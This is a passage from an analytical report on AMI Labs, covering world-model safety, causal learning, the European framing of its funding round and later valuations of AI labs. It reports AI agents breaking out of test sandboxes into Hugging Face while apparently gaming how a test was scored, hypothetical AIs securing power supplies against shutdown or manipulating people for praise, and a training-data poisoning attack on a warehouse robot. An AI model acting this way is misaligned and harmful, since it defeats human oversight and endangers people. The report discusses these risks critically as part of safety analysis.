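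Real systems will fall between these extremes, and better models may reduce harmful errors less than expected. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planner tends to favor actions that the model overrates, because it picks the action with the best predicted result. V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that controlled robot arms, considered 800 possible actions at a time. If a model badly overrated one action in a thousand, at random, a set of 800 would have a 55% chance of containing at least one overrated action, and the planner might well choose it.

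People also give more work to systems they trust. If a system's rate of serious errors fell by 90% but hospitals used it for a hundred times as many decisions, the number of serious errors would rise tenfold.

### Do world models learn causes?

Two things are correlated when they tend to happen together, but one causes the other only if changing it changes the other. In a factory where operators open a cooling valve whenever a tank heats up, an open valve is correlated with a hot tank. A model that learned only this correlation might predict that closing the valve would cool the tank.

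LeCun's own claim is narrower than Palmer's. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he distinguished models that predict what will happen next from models that predict what will happen after a particular intervention, and called only the second kind causal. V-JEPA 2 learned mainly by watching internet video, and then from a much smaller set of robot recordings that included actions. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), watching can teach a model that two events tend to occur together without teaching it what would happen if someone intervened.

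Recording the actions may not be enough either. The factory's records would show every time an operator opened the valve, but if operators opened it only when the tank was hot, the model would have little chance to learn what the valve does by itself.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that a version of JEPA can, under certain conditions, separate the hidden quantities that drive what it observes, such as a tank's temperature and pressure. The main condition is that different actions affect those quantities in sufficiently different ways. For *d* hidden quantities, the proof requires 2*d* + 1 suitably different actions, so a machine with ten hidden quantities would need 21. Liu, Huang and Shi also built a modified JEPA on this principle, and it recovered the hidden quantities better in visual tests. A world model can therefore learn causes if it gets the right data,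 but calling it a world model doesn't guarantee that it has learned them.

Palmer's description of LLMs has some support. *Causal-Audit* (2026) cites tests from 2023 to 2025 in which LLMs often relied on shallow correlations and reasoned inconsistently about interventions. But those tests predate the latest models, and LLM agents can also learn from interventions. For example, a coding agent can do a small experiment by changing one line and running the program to see what breaks.

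### What would AMI's failure prove?

AMI could fail even if world models are a good idea. Its best researchers might leave, its money might run out too soon, or a competitor might succeed first. Gamble lists several competitors, including 1X, which trains a world model for humanoid robots on internet video. If 1X succeeded and AMI didn't, AMI's investors would lose money even though world models had worked.

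LeCun's career includes a failure that proved little. He told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for over 15 years, "essentially failing the first 10 years", because he was trying to predict every pixel. A company founded on that method would probably have failed too, and onlookers might have wrongly concluded that world models don't work. He told Manyika that a scientific idea can take as long as thirty years to produce results, as deep learning did. That may be true, but it makes his theory very hard to disprove, since if AMI fails he can always say it was too early.

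To use invented numbers, suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that world models are the right direction, and gives AMI a 20% chance of succeeding if they are and 2% if they aren't. The observer should then lower the 50% only to about 45% if AMI fails, but raise it to about 91% if AMI succeeds.

AMI Labs could succeed without the rest of the industry being wrong. World models could run factories while LLMs wrote software, and LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful for coding and mathematics. He also expects language to serve as an interface to "a system that thinks", so one product could use both kinds of model.

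### LeCun's answer

LeCun thinks engineers can build safety into the systems he wants to make. These systems would predict the results of possible plans, score those results against a built-in objective, and reject any plan that broke fixed guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes his view as "safe by construction". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted this approach with fine-tuning, the extra training companies use to shape LLMs' behavior.

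This would be an advantage, because a fine-tuned LLM may refuse a dangerous request and then accept it when the user rewords it, whereas a limit inside the planner applies to every plan. LeCun also made a reasonable complaint about current agents at Brown University in April, when he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

But the limits apply to predicted results. In the hospital example, a rule against letting blood sugar fall below 80 would not have protected the patient, because the model predicted 120.

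Wang and colleagues point out that planning can also fail when every prediction is accurate, if the objective and limits leave out a hazard. This happened at the chemical plant, where the manager set a limit on the alarm but none on the gas in the air. Adding the missing limit is easy once someone has thought of it, but LeCun's approach depends on people thinking of such limits beforehand.

Steve Byrnes's *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) took this objection further. In his 2022 plan, LeCun gives an AI built-in drives, including equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, and suggests making it enjoy human company and praise. Byrnes argued that an AI driven to avoid "hunger" (a low battery) would have a reason to secure a power supply that people couldn't cut off, and that an AI that enjoyed praise might drug people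 into praising it. LeCun wanted the drives to be fixed so that the AI couldn't unlearn them, but that would also lock in any mistake in writing them.

Byrnes had to guess at many details because LeCun's plan gave few. A program that controls one cooling system also has little opportunity to seize anything. The objection becomes more serious as AMI gets closer to the "fairly universal intelligent systems" that LeCun has promised. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has a similar worry. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his view that an AI pursuing an ordinary goal could develop subgoals that make it want to get rid of people.

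### "Zero concerns"

LeCun was famous for dismissing such worries well before October 2026, when Fortune published an interview with him headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The article said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but it applied "zero concerns" to recent incidents of AI agents going rogue. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) made the same distinction. It matters because those incidents had already happened, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

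LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents during tests, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He has a point about the sandboxes, and Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had also criticized the labs' understanding of cybersecurity.

His remark about the agents helps his critics, though. If agents can do exactly what people ask and still break into another company, a clear objective is not enough to make a system safe. He may also be wrong about what happened, since the independent evaluator METR found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored. LeCun could fairly reply that these LLM agents lacked the guardrails he proposes, but nobody has yet shown that those guardrails would work in a system as capable as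 the one AMI wants to build.

Some of LeCun's reassurances cover only today's AI. In an interview in Tech Europe's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, he said he saw no danger in LLMs because he didn't think they were intelligent. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. These statements can't reassure Palmer, who was afraid of AI that does understand the world, and AMI raised $1.03 billion to build that kind of AI.

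LeCun argued in Seoul that AI would improve gradually, so no all-powerful system would suddenly appear, and that developing it with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets. The comparison with jets is reassuring about the fear of error, because investigators learned from decades of crashes and made flying very safe, and factories could learn from accidents in the same way. It is much less reassuring about a system whose first serious failure might be too large to recover from.

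He also told Manyika that machines would eventually match people in every domain, but that "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs a talented doctoral student. This is the relationship he wants, and his only explanation of how people would maintain it is the guardrails.

LeCun has a business interest in this dispute. AMI will need customers who are willing to let AI run expensive and dangerous machinery, so public fear could reduce its sales. In the Fortune interview he called Dario Amodei, who runs the rival lab Anthropic, "deluded", and described warnings that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He may still be right, but his confidence shouldn't count as independent evidence that the technology is safe.

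### Bhargava's question

Bhargava, who writes about business trends, took "excitement and concern" from Palmer's post and called world models "a space to watch". He mistakenly credited LeCun with a prediction by AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, that world models would become a buzzword. More usefully, he asked how a world model might be corrupted.

Palmer's two fears don't quite cover the danger of doctored training data. Someone could slip in recordings that make a warehouse robot treat anyone wearing a certain badge as empty floor. The model might pass every ordinary test, because nobody in the tests would be wearing the badge. Wang and colleagues describe attacks at all six stages of a world model's use, from collecting data to updating the model after it has acted.

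Nick Patience, the Futurum analyst, also had mixed feelings about AMI, but his doubts were about how soon industry could adopt its models. Palmer did not assess whether the price was fair. The errors he feared would delay sales, especially to hospitals. But he also feared an AI that understood the world completely, which is roughly what AMI's investors are hoping for and would be worth far more than $4.53 billion.

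## Did the round show Europe challenging Silicon Valley?

Many news outlets presented the round as a European challenge to Silicon Valley. They had some reason to, since AMI is a French company and three of its five lead investors are European. But AMI has as many known staff in New York as in Paris, and it probably trains its models on American chips. US startups together also raise as much as AMI did about every 15 hours.

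### The headlines

The Dutch outlet IO+ made the boldest version of the claim. *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026), published two days after the announcement, said in its headline that AMI was taking on Silicon Valley and called the round "a fierce challenge to American dominance". It also noted that AMI was avoiding direct competition with ChatGPT and Claude and might work with Meta on smart glasses. This makes the challenge a mild one, at least at first, since AMI is staying out of Silicon Valley's main business while hoping to sell to one of its largest companies.

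Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* emphasized "Europe's largest-ever seed round" and reported an appetite for startups that could challenge OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. European Business Magazine's *Yann LeCun Raises $1bn in Europe’s Biggest Ever AI Seed Round* treated LeCun's choice of Paris as a sign that Europe could now attract famous founders and billion-dollar investments. In France, French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Bets on Paris, Not Palo Alto, for AI's Next Revolution* had already told the story this way in December 2025, before AMI closed its round.

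Other reports led with the technology or LeCun's past. Bloomberg's report opened with the promise of AI that could handle the real world better than ChatGPT and didn't mention Paris until the third paragraph. Reuters introduced LeCun in its headline as Meta's former AI chief. *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*, from the German outlet The Decoder, also put the technology first, so the split wasn't simply between European and American journalists.

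Those reports were closer to how AMI's backers described the deal. Cathay Capital, whose venture arm co-led the round, referred in its press release to a "global investor base", which fits poorly with presenting AMI as a European champion.

### Praise from the French state

AFP reported that President Emmanuel Macron congratulated LeCun on X, writing, "This is the France of researchers, builders and the bold. Bravo!" He credited France rather than Europe. AMI's round gave him an example for an argument he had made a few weeks earlier at a summit in New Delhi. *France's AI Power Trio Macron, Mensch & LeCun Play the India Summit*, by O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, reports that he argued there for a "third way" in AI between American technology companies and the Chinese state.

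Nicolas Dufourcq, who runs the state investment bank Bpifrance, wrote on X that the bank was proud to support AMI as a shareholder, according to a summary in Blockchain.News' *Bpifrance Backs AMI* (2026). Three months later, the economy ministry added AMI to the Next40, its list of the 40 most innovative French startups, as Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported. Both show political support, which could help AMI win public contracts or resist a foreign takeover. They are poor evidence about the valuation, since Bpifrance had already invested and a president gains nothing by doubting a French success.

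Another shareholder, Pierre-Éric Leibovici, who founded the French venture firm Daphni, told VKTR that AMI could become the first European company as large as Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft. To be worth even $1 trillion, AMI would have to reach about 220 times its post-money valuation.

### LeCun's two arguments

LeCun supplied much of this framing himself. Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) reports that he told a Paris conference on 4 December 2025 that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models" and that work on alternatives had to happen outside it, in Paris. He repeated the criticism at the VivaTech fair in June. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, his explanation is that the big labs hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying something else.

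In a January interview with MIT Technology Review, he also presented AMI as neither Chinese nor American.

Journalists tended to merge these arguments, but they need different evidence. If the trouble with Silicon Valley is that everyone there thinks alike, a laboratory in New York or Montreal avoids that problem as well as one in Paris. AMI's choice of offices fits that argument. In July, LeCun said the company's absence from the US west coast and China was "by design for now", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. But if customers want a company that isn't American, the New York office and the American shareholders matter a good deal.

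The argument about groupthink has some support. Pim de Witte, the Dutch founder of General Intuition, which trains AI on video game clips, shared the stage with LeCun in December and said he had found it "much easier to find great people here in Europe". He thought too many people in the US believed only in LLMs. Still, Silicon Valley can't be focused entirely on LLMs, because Nvidia and Waymo develop world models there, and World Labs does so in nearby San Francisco.

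### Where the people are

AMI's headquarters are in Paris, and French company filings record the round, so its investors appear to have bought shares in a French company. Many European startups instead create an American parent company to suit American investors, which puts them under American law. The French government can block some foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI.

The staff are more spread out. French Tech Journal pieced together an undated organization chart from public announcements and LinkedIn. It lists 27 people, including LeCun, whom it places in both Paris and New York. The table covers the other 26, with research roles judged from job titles and biographies.

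| Office | People | In research roles |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 4 |
| New York | 10 | 9 |
| Singapore | 4 | 4 |
| Montreal | 2 | 2 |

Paris has most of the management, and New York has nearly half of the researchers. Three of the four researchers in Paris are doctoral students. This split doesn't fit well with LeCun's statement that this work had to be done in Paris, though the chart may have missed people and hiring could quickly change the balance.

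It fits better with another remark he made in December, that AMI would be a "global entity" with research around the world, particularly in Europe, where he thought talented people weren't reaching their potential. AMI has already hired some of them. Laurent Solly, its chief operating officer, helped make Meta's Paris laboratory the company's largest AI lab outside the US, and several people in AMI's Paris office came from Meta.

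People in Singapore and Abu Dhabi also had local reasons to welcome the deal, whether or not they saw it as a European victory. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, published an account that opened with the participation of two Singaporean companies, Temasek and Sea, and gave the sum in Singapore dollars first. In it, LeCun called Singapore "a very important location for us" and praised its talent. Min Lin, who heads AMI's Singapore office, used to work for Sea. In the Middle East, SceneNow (2026) described the Abu Dhabi firm Shorooq as the round's representative from the Middle East and North Africa.

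### Who owns it and who would profit

Among the lead investors, Cathay Innovation, Hiro Capital and HV Capital are European, and Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions are American. LeCun said in July that AMI's investors were about 40% European, 33% American and 27% Asian.

If those percentages refer to money rather than the number of investors, European investors would own about 9.1% of AMI, Americans 7.5% and Asians 6.1%, which together make up the 22.7% sold in the round. The founders and any other earlier shareholders held the other 77.3%. Americans therefore own too little to control AMI, even though Greycroft's Dana Settle sits on the board.

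Profits would follow the same pattern. If AMI paid $100 million in dividends, and every share received the same amount, American investors would get about $7.5 million and European investors about $9.1 million. Most of the rest would go to the six founders. Three are in Paris, one is in New York, one is in Montreal, and LeCun is in both Paris and New York. France would also tax profits that AMI made there.

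A sale could change this. LeBrun has sold two startups to American companies, VirtuOz to Nuance and Wit.ai to Meta. If an American company bought AMI, its European shareholders would be paid, but the buyer would keep later profits and make later decisions. France's power to block a takeover might then matter more than what Macron wrote in March.

### Whose chips, whose customers

AI sovereignty is a country's or region's ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. AMI has some sovereignty in computing, but not much. The French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle reported a contract between AMI and Nebius, according to a forecast by FutureSearch. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) describes Nebius as an Amsterdam-based cloud company that gives AI labs access to Nvidia's chips. AMI's cloud provider is therefore European but relies on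 American chips. Nvidia can also earn money from AMI's computing long before any shareholder receives a dividend.

LeCun said in December that training world models took a few thousand chips, far fewer than the leading LLM companies use. A European cloud provider can supply that many, but AMI would still depend on Nvidia, which no European company can replace. US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to France would therefore hurt AMI regardless of who owned the data center.

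It is too early to know whether AMI's customers will be European. Its first partner, Nabla, has French roots but depends heavily on American health systems, and according to Becher, LeCun has suggested that Meta could be one of AMI's first customers. Toyota and Samsung, two other possible customers, are Asian. Investors should want AMI to sell everywhere, but if its first large contracts came from Meta, that would weaken the case for calling it Europe's challenge to Silicon Valley.

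### A "polite fiction"?

Pärson (2026) made the best-argued attack on this kind of optimism, though he didn't mention AMI. In *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI*, published in Fortune on 22 April, six weeks after the round, he argued that European startups run on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, reach their customers through Apple and Google, and grow with American money, and that "sovereignty is a polite fiction" when all of that is American.

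The article disclosed that Pärson is a partner at Northzone, a venture firm whose investments include European technology companies that could benefit from the policies he wants. According to his most useful figures, European and American AI startups raise about the same amount in their early stages, but the Americans raise six times as much by the later stages. In those later stages, 73% of European AI companies' lead investors are American.

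AMI does better than the companies Pärson describes, and only its chips clearly match them. Most of its lead investors are European, its reported cloud provider is Dutch, and it plans to sell to factories and hospitals, so it shouldn't need an app store to reach its customers.

Later funding rounds are the greater danger, because AMI will probably need more money before it earns much. If it sold a 20% stake in another round and American investors bought all of it, their share would rise from about 7.5% to 26%, while the current European investors' share would fall from 9.1% to 7.3%. Three such rounds would give Americans about 53% of AMI without an acquisition.

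Pärson also quoted the former British politician Nick Clegg, who has warned that Europe risks becoming a "vassal state". Clegg is a general partner at Hiro Capital, according to French Tech Journal, and the firm took a small step towards addressing that risk by co-leading AMI's round.

The best reply to Pärson is that sovereignty comes in degrees and some kinds of dependence are much more dangerous than others. Sacra's *AMI Labs non-US non-China AI alternative* argues that an aerospace company, hospital or public agency in Europe might approve a Paris lab with investors from several regions more easily than a large American cloud company. These buyers want legal comfort and political independence as well as a good model. In July, after US export controls had affected two of Anthropic's models, LeCun similarly said that many companies were wary of models that political decisions could switch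 off.

Whether customers can keep running AMI's models matters more here than who owns its shares. According to Sacra's company report, AMI plans to offer its models both as an online service and as software that businesses can download and run on their own computers. If a German steelworks rented an American model over the internet, a US government order could cut off its access overnight. A downloaded AMI model would keep working, even if AMI had trained it on Nvidia chips with partly American money. The steelworks might lose access to updates or new chips, but it would have time to find a replacement.

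This is a good reason for a European company to prefer AMI, but AMI doesn't have a product yet. Sacra notes that Mistral already sells private installations to customers who want this kind of independence. On LeCun's longest timetable, AMI might not offer the general systems he has promised until 2031, and a buyer worried about Washington today can't wait that long.

### A record that lasted 48 days

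LeCun called the round "probably the largest for a European company" among seed rounds, and that appears to have been true in March. But PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026) ranked AMI's €883 million fifth among European venture deals of all kinds that quarter. Britain's Nscale, which runs data centers, raised almost twice as much, and NEURA Robotics, Wayve and Cloover also raised more.

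On 27 April, 48 days after AMI's announcement, Ineffable Intelligence took the record for Europe's largest seed round, according to both Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) and the company's law firm, Cooley. It raised $1.1 billion at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, compared with AMI's $4.53 billion. David Silver, who had led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded the London company to build an AI that learns from its own experience without relying on human data.

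AMI could still claim the record for the European Union, which Britain left in 2020. Its ownership also gives it a better claim than Ineffable to be Europe's challenger. The American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led Ineffable's round. Quartz (2026) lists Google and Nvidia among the other investors, and Nvidia reportedly invested at least $250 million. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund also took part. Pärson was complaining about roughly this situation, in which much of the money behind Europe's new seed record came from Silicon Valley.

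The two rounds partly support LeCun. Within seven weeks, two European labs had each raised over a billion dollars for research that didn't depend on making LLMs larger.

### Set against the American totals

European startups were on course to raise $81 billion in 2026, up 62% on the year before, according to Saillofest (2026), in *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse*, citing a report by the London venture firm Atomico. But Europe fell further behind the US that year. US startups raised $450 billion in the first nine months, 7.4 times as much as European startups raised in the same period, compared with 3.4 times in 2017.

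Those totals cover all technology. *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) gives Crunchbase's third-quarter figures for AI alone.

| What investors funded in 2026 | Amount | AMI's $1.03 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All European tech startups, full-year forecast | $81 billion | 1.3% |
| All US tech startups, January to September | $450 billion | 0.2% |
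| European AI companies, third quarter | $18.8 billion | 5.5% |
| North American AI companies, third quarter | $61 billion | 1.7% |
| OpenAI, first quarter | $110 billion | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $65 billion | 1.6% |

In the third quarter, North American AI companies raised only about 3.2 times as much as European ones, a much smaller gap than before, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had no new giant rounds. In the first half of the year, the two companies raised $175 billion, or 45% of the $392 billion that *Europe Posted Its Strongest Venture Funding Quarter In 4 Years* gives for all North American startups. That was also more than twice the total expected for Europe for the whole year.

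A comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair to AMI, which doesn't want to serve hundreds of millions of chatbot users and says it needs far fewer chips. If LeCun is right about the chips, AMI could accomplish a lot with a billion dollars. But one seed round can't show that Europe as a whole is catching up, and the total overstates how much Europe invested. Funding statistics usually go by where a startup is based, so all $1.03 billion counts as European, although about $620 million came from outside Europe if LeCun's percentages refer to money.

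Mistral raised €3 billion in the third quarter, the largest venture round ever for a European company and more than three times AMI's total. Mistral makes LLMs, the technology that LeCun accuses Silicon Valley of being hypnotized by.

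## Have later deals and events supported the critics or the enthusiasts?

By December 2026 nobody had published a new price for AMI's shares, so it was still unclear whether investors had overpaid in March. Deals for similar companies supported the enthusiasts. Several labs raised money at much higher valuations, and the chipmaker AMD bought World Labs for $8.2 billion. But a sale of AMI at that price would give its March investors only 1.8 times their money, a poor return for such a risky investment.

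### AMI's own record

AMI spent the rest of 2026 doing research, as it had said it would. It announced no product or revenue, and Nabla remained its only named partner. Sacra put AMI's hiring target at 30 to 50 people within six months of launch. French Tech Journal's organization chart, which is undated and possibly incomplete, lists 27. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* reports that AMI also hired a vice president of finance, but a company with a billion dollars needs one even if it expects no sales soon.

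The same tracker's timeline, last updated on 12 October, shows no funding round after March. On 21 October, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) still identified AMI by the roughly $1 billion it had raised in March. The $3.5 billion valuation has therefore not been tested by a later funding round.

AMI has no product yet, but that doesn't support the critics so far, because LeCun had promised a year of research and LeBrun expected the first usable technology in about early 2027. AMI's survival doesn't support the enthusiasts either. If it spends its money evenly over five years, it still has about $875 million, so it would almost certainly still be in business even if the research were going badly.

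On 5 October, five researchers including LeCun and Rabbat released H-JEPA, a stack of JEPA models in which the upper levels predict further ahead and set intermediate goals for the lower ones. All five listed AMI as their affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by its staff had ties to their previous employers. In a simulated maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. H-JEPA addresses a known weakness, since Meta's robot arms had needed people to supply the intermediate goals, but success in a simulated maze doesn't show that it would work in a factory.

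A related project, RoboJEPA, enlarged the predictor to 8 billion parameters and found that planning improved with more computing power. If that continues, AMI can improve its models by spending its money on chips, as its investors presumably hope.

### What AMD bought

The sale of World Labs is the closest thing to a market test of AMI's price. On 28 September, AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in AMD shares (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist.

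In February, investors had reportedly valued World Labs at about $5 billion. If that figure included the $1 billion they put in, the sale price about seven months later was 64% higher. If it didn't, the company was worth $6 billion after the round, and the increase was 37%.

A sale like this is better evidence of value than another private round. The valuation in a private round is calculated from the price of a minority stake, often one with special rights. In a sale, the buyer pays for the whole company, so $8.2 billion was the total available to all of World Labs' owners. They received shares in a listed company, which they can eventually sell for cash, rather than a higher valuation on paper.

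AMD's motives also differed from an investor's. A startup investor can profit if a later investor pays more, even if the startup never earns anything. AMD was absorbing World Labs, so it had to expect some use from the technology or the staff.

But AMD already had ties to World Labs. It had invested in the February round and had worked with the company on its chips since 2025. Li described AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as a great friend and an early investor in World Labs. Knowing the company well could have helped Su judge it better than a stranger could, but she was also deciding what to pay for a business she had already backed.

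AMD wanted World Labs partly for its research, which it expected to show how demands on AI hardware were changing and to guide its own plans for chips and software, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*. If the research helps AMD take even a little business from Nvidia, the purchase could pay off even if few people ever buy a World Labs product. A carmaker or an ordinary venture fund would not get that benefit.

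Payment in shares adds some uncertainty. If AMD's shares fell by 30% before the sellers could sell them, the $8.2 billion in shares would be worth about $5.7 billion, less than the higher reading of World Labs' value in February. An AI bubble could also have inflated both AMD's shares and the company bought with them.

### How much the sale says about AMI

AMD's purchase shows that a large company would pay billions for a team working on world models. That helps AMI's investors most if AMI disappoints, because a rich buyer might still want its researchers, as Microsoft wanted Inflection's.

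However, AMI and World Labs are quite different companies. World Labs had spent more than two years building its models and was already selling Marble. According to Dina (2026), in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*, its newest model, Atlas, predicts what a scene would look like from other camera positions. AMI is building models that predict abstract representations, and has nothing on sale. Their work may become more similar, since AMD, in its March statement *Investing in World Labs* (2026), looked forward to "action-conditioned simulation", meaning virtual worlds that respond to what someone does in them.

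If AMI sold for $8.2 billion, matching World Labs' value, its investors would make a modest return. Their 22.7% stake would bring in about $1.86 billion on the $1.03 billion they invested. To triple their money, they would need a sale at $13.6 billion, assuming AMI never sells more shares. The best available price for a world-model company therefore supports the view that $3.5 billion was not absurd, but it is well below the price that would make AMI a bargain.

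The sale also barely changes Etzioni's arithmetic, because a moderate success adds little for a fund that needs an enormous one. A fund that put $10 million into each of the twelve labs in his table, including World Labs, at the valuations he listed might get $14 million to $16 million back from World Labs. If it wanted ten times its money overall and the other ten labs became worthless, AMI would have to be worth about $537 billion, down from $544 billion before the sale.

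Li's decision to sell can also support the critics. Someone convinced that World Labs would soon be worth $100 billion would have been reluctant to accept $8.2 billion. She explained that AI without a focused hardware effort is "hobbled in efficiency". If she is right, AMI has the same problem, because it doesn't make chips either. She may still expect to profit from the technology's growth through her AMD shares, so the sale doesn't prove she has lost faith in it.

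### Private valuations rose faster

Investors in private rounds were more generous than AMD. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October. It wants to train AI with less data and computing power. Like AMI, it had no product on sale, yet its valuation had quadrupled since January.

If Flapping Airplanes' $6 billion valuation includes the new money, the existing owners' shares were worth $5 billion after the round, about 3.3 times the January valuation of roughly $1.5 billion. Their shares had quadrupled in value only if the $6 billion excludes the new money. In either case, the company was valued above AMI's $4.53 billion.

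Mirendil, another San Francisco lab, launched in June with $200 million at a valuation of around $1 billion. Five months later it raised $1 billion more (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). The company didn't disclose its new valuation, but it was reported in September to be discussing one of $5 billion.

| Company | Earlier valuation | Later price | Increase |
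|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | about $5 billion, February | $8.2 billion, sale of the whole company | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Flapping Airplanes | about $1.5 billion, January | $6 billion, private round | 4 times |
| Mirendil | about $1 billion, June | $5 billion, reported talks | 5 times |
| AMI | $4.53 billion, March | none | unknown |

World Labs, the only company in the table that was bought outright, rose the least in value. Part of the reason is that it started from a higher valuation, and small companies can multiply in value more easily. But the pattern also fits the critics' complaint that private investors were pricing labs by what the next investor might pay.

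Valuations also rose for companies with customers. Cognition, which makes the AI programming tool Devin, raised more than $3 billion in December at a valuation of $78 billion, three times its May valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation*). Its annualized revenue was above $1.4 billion, so investors valued it at roughly 56 times revenue. At that ratio, a company worth $4.53 billion would have annual revenue of about $81 million.

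When investors are paying more for nearly everything in AI, a lab's rising valuation is weak evidence that its own research is going well. AMI could probably have raised money at a higher price in October without having achieved anything since March. A higher price wouldn't have resolved Etzioni's doubts, which were about the prices of the whole group.

### The failures nobody announces

Funding announcements make labs as a group look more successful than they are, because companies publicize higher valuations but can keep quiet about failed attempts to raise money. Radical Ventures counted more than 40 neolabs, so three companies whose valuations rose can't show how the typical one is doing.

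Older cases give some idea of what can go wrong. Adept, a lab founded in 2022 to build AI agents, was valued at about $1 billion the next year. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its staff. The Paris company H raised $220 million in May 2024, and three of its five founders left within about three months. Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel and Bpifrance backed H and later AMI. H carried on and released products, so a company can survive losing founders, but the episode shows how quickly the team that investors paid for can break up.

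These deals and events don't show whether the critics or the enthusiasts of March 2026 were right. Most labs that raised hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and 2026 have enough money to survive for years, whether or not their ideas are good. Failures would show up when the labs next need cash and investors have results to judge.

The AI bubble had not burst by autumn, although total private funding for AI companies fell during the year. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which uses Crunchbase figures, puts it at $242 billion in the first quarter, about $143.5 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third. Those totals include OpenAI's $122 billion round, which closed at the end of the first quarter, and the $65 billion Anthropic raised in the second. Without the two deals, the totals are about $120 billion, $79 billion and $102 billion, so funding for everyone else fell and then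 partly recovered.

### Anthropic and the $1.3 trillion winner

Etzioni's largest figure was the roughly $1.3 trillion he calculated a lone survivor among his twelve labs would have to be worth. That seemed less far-fetched after Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported that month in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

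The offer price implied that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so it had passed Etzioni's threshold before trading began, within six years of its founding. Like OpenAI, it was a research lab without a product when it first raised money, $124 million in 2021.

Anthropic's first round was only about an eighth the size of AMI's, though. It raised much larger sums after it had models people could try and, later, paying customers, and it had very large revenue by the time it went public. Its success is a good argument for funding research before there is a product, but a much weaker one for a $3.5 billion valuation at that stage, because the people who made the most money on Anthropic invested at far lower valuations.

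Anthropic was also not one of Etzioni's twelve labs. Its success shows that the potential payoff is big enough, but not whether any of the twelve will achieve it. Anthropic may even make that harder for them, since it can now use its shares and the cash it raised to hire the researchers that smaller labs need.

In June, LeCun warned of "a big bubble explosion" among companies like Anthropic. The flotation five months later did little to support him, because public investors were eager to buy shares in one of those companies. He could still be right, since share prices are also high just before a bubble bursts. The company's shares fell below the offer price within a week, then rose to about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune. That implies a swing of more than $650 billion in under two weeks. If public investors disagree that much about a company whose revenue they can examine,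 there is little reason to treat AMI's $3.5 billion valuation as precise.

### Did every company become a world-model company?

Entrepreneur Loop's *The ‘Maverick’ Founder* quotes LeBrun telling TechCrunch in March that "world models" would be "the next buzzword" and that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Counted from AMI's announcement, the six months ended on 10 September.

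LeBrun's "every company" was an exaggeration, but if he was broadly right, companies that had not used the label should have adopted it while looking for investors, and startups without it should have struggled to raise large sums.

There is decent evidence that the term "world model" became fashionable. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* described a "plethora" of announcements under that label over the past year. People also stretched the term's meaning. Blankenhorn, in *World Models and the AI Hype Cycle*, defined a world model as a set of human-coded facts that an LLM must check before it answers. LeCun wants almost the opposite, a system that learns how the world works by watching it.

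But a term's popularity doesn't prove that startups changed their names for money. In a May article about world models, Goldman included Niantic Spatial, which grew out of the mapping technology behind Pokémon Go, but described its product as "large geospatial models". The broader label may have come from the journalist.

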